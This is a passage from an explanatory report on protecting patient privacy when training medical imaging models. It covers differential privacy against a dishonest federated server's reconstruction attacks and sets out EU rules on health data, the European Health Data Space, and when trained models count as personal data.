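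An earlier version, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), describes the attackers in detail. The worst-case attacker has the target image. The realistic attacker is a dishonest server in a federated project. It alters the model much as MediLeak does, sets the batch size to one and knows only the dimensions of the images.

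The researchers ran their tests on more than a million CT, MRI and ultrasound images and about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. They measured accuracy with Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones. The last two columns show the theoretical limit on the worst-case attacker's ability to rebuild images and the share of images that the dishonest server rebuilt.

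| Images | Epsilon | Accuracy score | Worst-case limit | Rebuilt by the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, MRI and ultrasound | 1 | 0.65 | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 32 | 0.70 | 13% | 0% |
| | 1 trillion | 0.71 | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 0.72 | 100% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 1 | 0.16 | 0.03% | 0% |
| | 20 | 0.43 | 22% | 0% |
| | 1 billion | 0.52 | 100% | 0% |
| | No noise | 0.52 | 100% | 100% |

An epsilon of a trillion gives no meaningful formal privacy guarantee, yet the attack failed completely because the noise was much larger than the gradients the attack relied on. In the attack, the server recovers each pixel by dividing one gradient by another. Clipping caps the length of the whole gradient at C, and a 224 by 224 pixel image spreads that length over at least 50,176 weights, so the gradient for a typical weight is at most C ÷ 224, or about 0.0045C. The noise on each weight had a standard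 deviation of 0.054C, about 12 times as large.

An attacker who already has the image can compare the expected gradient with the noisy one across all the weights. The combined signal has the full length C, about 18 times the noise. The same small amount of noise can therefore ruin a reconstruction but barely affect membership inference.

Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without differential privacy is negligent, since a little noise barely reduces performance. Their case is strongest for small datasets. On 131 CT scans of the liver, a private model at an epsilon of 8 could barely outline tumours, with an overlap score of 3% compared with 28% without noise. At an epsilon of a billion, it did as well as the model trained without noise. A hospital with so little data will not choose an epsilon of 1, so its realistic alternative to a very large epsilon is no noise.

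Ziller's team acknowledges that other researchers regard even budgets of 8 to 32 as meaningless. The worst-case column supports them, because it shows that the mathematical guarantee no longer rules out any reconstruction. The remaining evidence of protection is that one attack failed, and a better one may succeed. The server in this test did not use an image generator trained on medical scans, which would have left it fewer details to recover. A server could also average away some of the noise by sending out the same altered model over many rounds. The team counted an image as rebuilt only if its structural similarity to the original exceeded 0.8, but in the experiments by Badiya and colleagues faces were recognisable at an average of 0.585. Ziller's team warns that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit.

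Membership in the collection also matters more than the team acknowledges, because it reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the collection was ill. Insurers, employers and thieves sometimes have a person's X-ray but not the study's data.

If no stricter setting leaves the model usable, a hospital should still add a small amount of noise as a precaution against reconstruction, even though epsilon will be vast. Telling patients that such a model is "differentially private" would mislead them, because they would reasonably expect a guarantee. Chest X-ray models seldom need such a large epsilon to remain usable. Ziller's team trained every model from random weights, whereas both Aachen studies started from models pretrained on chest X-rays and lost only about 0.05 of AUC at an epsilon of about 1. Hospitals have little experience with this decision, though. Rahimian and colleagues identified only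 one possible example of differential privacy at scale in healthcare, a release of records from Israel's national register of births.

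## The European Health Data Space and the legal status of trained models

Encryption and noise limit what a federated project reveals, but a hospital in the European Union also has to know whether the law treats its model updates and the finished model as patient data. If it does, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires the hospital to have a legal ground for sharing them. A second law, the European Health Data Space, will require hospitals to supply records for approved research, including AI training, from 2029.

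### Health data under the GDPR

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about a person whom somebody could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. It does not cover anonymous information, but it normally covers pseudonymised records. Anyone who uses personal data needs a legal basis from Article 6, such as consent, a task in the public interest, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh.

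Health data need a second justification because Article 9 of the GDPR bans their use unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, medical care, scientific research and public health, which covers protection against serious cross-border threats. The public health and research exceptions apply only alongside an EU or national law that contains safeguards for patients. Each country may also add its own conditions, so a team that wants X-rays from three countries can face three sets of rules, and only one of them may require consent.

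*Linking health data with trust* (2026), from the EU-funded heart disease project CVDLINK, states that the GDPR requires explicit patient consent for processing health data. This is a common mistake, since consent is only one of the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing such data.

The GDPR's text stayed the same during the pandemic, but governments relied more heavily on its existing exceptions. In April 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued guidance that these exceptions could support COVID-19 research without consent where EU or national law allowed it. Governments took different approaches. England, where the GDPR still applied in 2020, combined it with emergency notices that lifted doctors' separate duty of confidentiality, while Germany's Corona-Datenspende app relied on volunteers.

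*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space, gives an example of the improvisation. In 2020 the European Commission hurriedly adapted an existing computer system so that countries could share the records of COVID-19 patients who moved between them. The regulation calls this "only an emergency solution" and sets out a permanent one.

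### Applying for hospital records

Suppose a new respiratory virus appears in 2030, and a Portuguese company wants chest X-rays and test results from hospitals in Portugal and Spain to train a detector. The request would go through five steps.

1. The company finds suitable records in a public catalogue of datasets.
2. It sends one application to Portugal's health data access body, the public authority that decides on such requests. The system forwards the application to Spain's.
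3. Each body decides on the records in its own country. It checks the purpose, the need for the data, the company's expertise and safeguards, and its legal basis under the GDPR, and then issues or refuses a permit.
4. The hospitals deliver the records to the access bodies, which prepare them.
5. The company trains its model inside a secure environment.

The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms as part of health research. Only public bodies and contractors working for them may use the data for public health surveillance, policymaking and official statistics. The company would therefore have to apply as a researcher unless a public health agency had hired it.

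The permit must describe the purpose in detail. Access bodies must publish applications soon after receiving them and publish their decisions, with reasons, within 30 working days. Under such a system, England's GPs could have learned about Foresight before its training began.

The regulation forbids permit holders from using the records to raise insurance premiums, refuse loans, offer people worse job terms or make other decisions that harm them. They also may not use the records for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons, and they may not try to identify patients. These bans apply to data obtained under a permit, but it is less clear whether they also apply to a model trained on that data. An insurer that bought the finished detector and ran it on its own customers' X-rays could argue that it was not using any data obtained under the permit.

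Access bodies must supply anonymous data if that is enough for the purpose. A detector has to learn from individual X-rays, so the company would ask for pseudonymised records and explain why it needs them. Only the access body or a trusted third party would hold the key. The re-identification studies showed that a chest X-ray can still identify a patient without the key.

In a federated project such as EXAM, each hospital decides whether to join, but under the European Health Data Space a public authority makes that decision and hospitals cannot refuse. Patients gain a published decision with reasons, but lose the protection of a hospital that might have refused.

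### The secure environment and the penalties

Only the people named in the permit may enter the secure environment, each with a personal login. The operator must keep records of their activity for at least a year and have the system audited regularly. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The operator must delete the data within six months of the permit's end. UK Biobank, by contrast, had to ask hundreds of institutions to confirm that they had deleted their copies.

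The access body must review every file that the company asks to download, because only non-personal data may leave the environment. This review is simple for a table of accuracy scores, but a trained detector consists of millions of weights, and the access body would have to decide whether they contain personal data. If it could not rule that out, the detector would have to stay inside the environment, where no hospital could use it on patients.

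The heaviest fines apply to banned uses, taking personal data out of the environment, and identifying or trying to identify patients. They run up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For lesser breaches, such as working outside the terms of a permit, the limits are €10 million and 2%. Access bodies can also revoke a permit and exclude a user from the system for up to five years.

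Hospitals that deliver records late or obstruct a request risk a fine for each day of delay. But each country decides whether its access bodies can impose administrative fines on public bodies, so public hospitals and universities may be exempt.

### The right to opt out

Patients can opt out of secondary use, meaning any use of their records beyond the purpose for which a hospital collected them. They can do so at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Under the regulation, countries can no longer require consent for secondary use, but they can add safeguards for genetic data, biobanks and wellness apps.

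Critics find the opt-out too weak. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, argued during negotiations on the law that hospitals should have to ask patients first. An opt-out protects only people who know about it, and this one has four further limits.

The right to opt out applies only to permits that an access body issues after the patient opts out. If a woman opts out in June 2030 and a company received its ten-year permit in May, her records can stay in the project until 2040. The right also does not cover datasets in which nobody can identify her records any more, and it does not require the company to remove what a trained model has already learned from them.

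The most important limit on opt-outs in an epidemic is that a country may pass a law overriding them. Only public health bodies, or organisations working for a public authority, could use the override. They would have to show that they could not get the data in time by other means, and the data would have to be for a public task such as surveillance or research of important public interest. The regulation's preamble gives cross-border health threats and emerging diseases as examples. Patients' opt-outs are therefore most likely to be overridden in an epidemic like the one for which governments gathered records in 2020.

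The argument for overriding patients' refusals is that refusals can distort the data, a risk that England's mass opt-outs of 2021 also raised. Because each country decides whether to allow overrides, a detector trained on Portuguese and Spanish records could use everyone's records from one country but only those of people who had not refused from the other.

### How long a permit could take

Researchers have the opposite worry, that permits will come too late. The regulation limits how long each step may take.

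| Step | Company | Public health body |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a complete application | 3 months, or 6 if extended | 2 months, or 3 if extended |
| Hospitals deliver the records | 3 months, or 6 if extended | 3 months, or 6 if extended |
| Access body makes them available | 2 months | 2 months |
| Total | 8 months, or 14 | 7 months, or 11 |

After an eight-month wait from the beginning of March 2020, the company would have started training only around the time EXAM's team released its finished model. The access body can also set a longer period for the last step. The preamble says that EU bodies should ordinarily have data in less than two months, but the articles, which are binding, shorten only the decision on the application.

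These are maximum times, and an access body could decide within days. But in Finland, where the agency Findata has issued permits under a similar national law since 2020, researchers have complained of delays and high costs.

The best remedy is to apply for a permit before an epidemic. A public health agency can ask for regular updates to the data over several years. With a standing permit for records of respiratory illness, it could therefore start work as soon as a new virus appeared and hire a company to train the detector. It might need an amended permit if the original named only influenza. A separate EU law, the Data Act, lets public bodies demand data from companies in a public emergency, but it does not cover records held by public hospitals.

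### Dates and preparations

No developer can apply yet. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, and its parts take effect over ten years.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Countries must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have set the rules for secure environments and the network between countries |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use begins for most data, including hospital records, disease registries, biobanks and wellness apps |
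| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use extends to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials and research cohorts |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the secondary-use network |

The European Health Data Space would not cover the blood gene-activity data used in the swarm learning experiments until 2031. Hospital record systems also have until 2031 to handle scans and laboratory results in a common European format, so developers who request X-rays in 2029 may have to reconcile each hospital's format themselves. Makers of wellness apps, which American health privacy law mostly does not cover, will have to supply data unless they are very small.

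In late 2026 the Commission was still writing the detailed rules. forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission* reports that the Commission sought comments on draft technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the secondary-use network. Other recent steps concern patient care, not research. *EU sets digital ID rules for cross-border health data exchange* (Macdonald, 2026) describes how patients and doctors will prove their identity on a separate network for treatment abroad. Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026) covers a November measure to let people download their records in a standard form.

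### Federated learning is still a use of patient data

*TechDispatch Federated Learning* (2025) argues that the GDPR can still apply to a federated project even though the project sends no records to a central server. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote the paper with Spain's data protection agency (AEPD). It examines the training at each site, the updates, and the finished model for personal data.

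The GDPR applies most clearly to training. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients' records is using personal data, so it needs a legal basis, must tell patients and must keep the records secure. Keeping the records on site avoids a transfer but does not remove these duties. The paper also notes that federated learning does not reduce the amount of data each site uses.

AEPD and EDPS judge updates by whether anyone could extract information about an individual from them. They consider reconstruction difficult and in most cases perhaps impossible, and think sharing updates is less risky than sharing records. But they warn against assuming that updates are anonymous, and want each project to assess the risk before it starts. The evidence on gradient inversion supports assessing each project separately, because an update based on one X-ray can reveal far more than one based on hundreds.

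CVDLINK's article makes the assumption the paper warns against, stating that updates "carry no personal information". It also recommends adding noise to the updates to make patients' records harder to reconstruct, which would be unnecessary if the statement were true. British advice is similar to the EDPS's. RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), on a UK government blog, tells organisations to consider attackers who see a single site's update, watch the model change over time or manipulate it. Organisations that find a risk should add other protections.

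Hospitals in the EU will still be able to run federated projects by agreement among themselves, without waiting for a permit, because the regulation does not replace existing arrangements. But the rule that stops countries from requiring consent covers only secondary use under the regulation, so the hospitals would still have to meet each country's conditions.

Using federated learning within the European Health Data Space may be harder. The preamble favours bringing questions to the data "whenever possible", but hospitals ordinarily deliver their records to an access body. The closest match to federated learning is the special status for trusted data holders, which would let a hospital group assess applications and give approved users access in its own secure environment, so the records could stay there. However, if every model update counted as a download, the access body would have to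 check each one, and a project the size of EXAM, with twenty sites and 200 rounds, would produce 4,000.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board dealt with finished models in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* explains that the answer depends on whether someone can infer or extract personal data from the model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it meets two conditions:

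- The likelihood that someone could extract data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, even by accident, is also insignificant.

Both conditions take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The board expects developers to document their reasoning and to test the model against known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction.

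The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". CURIAL's network, with about 290 weights and thousands of training records, would probably meet the standard, although an unusual patient could still affect the network. An X-ray network with millions of weights, trained on a few dozen patients, probably would not. A developer can use differential privacy as evidence for the regulator, but if epsilon is large, they would also have to report how well attacks on the model worked.

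The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use. Patients could still complain about the training, but they could not use the GDPR to stop hospitals from running the model. In a dispute like the one over Foresight, an objection would therefore be much more useful before training than afterwards.

### Whose ability to identify patients counts

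A coordinating server may be unable to identify anyone from an update that the hospital could easily link to a patient. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a similar problem in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had asked shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The EDPS objected that the board had not told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

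The court ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the board could identify the people, so it had to tell them about possible recipients when it collected their comments.

The ruling suggests that the same model update in federated learning can have a different legal status for each party. The hospital has the records and can test which patients influenced the update, so it should treat the update as personal data unless it can show that nothing about an individual can be extracted from it. The hospital should also tell patients which parties will receive the update. A software company that runs the server and has no patient records could more plausibly treat the update as anonymous, especially if secure aggregation lets it see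 only the sum of the hospitals' updates.

A university that already held copies of the patients' records, much as Oxford did in CURIAL, would be in a weaker position because it could try a membership attack like the one by Raggio and colleagues.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not count as personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the European Data Protection Board and the EDPS objected, and the head of the EDPS warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council, which represents the national governments, agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add wording on pseudonymisation.

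The dispute matters less for hospitals than it may seem, because under the court's ruling, whether pseudonymised data count as personal data already depends on who holds them. The Commission's version would mainly have made it easier for the operator of a coordinating server to argue that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The Council's position also contains a clause on using personal data for AI, which noyb's *AI* (2026) calls a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that AI companies would automatically be treated as having a legitimate interest in using personal data, and that the clause offers no real safeguards because the ones it mentions apply anyway. The clause would affect hospital records less than social media posts, because health data also need an exception from the ban in Article 9, and a developer using the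 European Health Data Space would still need a permit. But the Council also wants to allow the use of sensitive data to train AI, subject to new safeguards.

Business groups have the opposite complaint. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv accuses the Council of retreating from simplification. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament agrees on its position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until a new law passes, hospitals have to work with the current definition and the court's interpretation of it.
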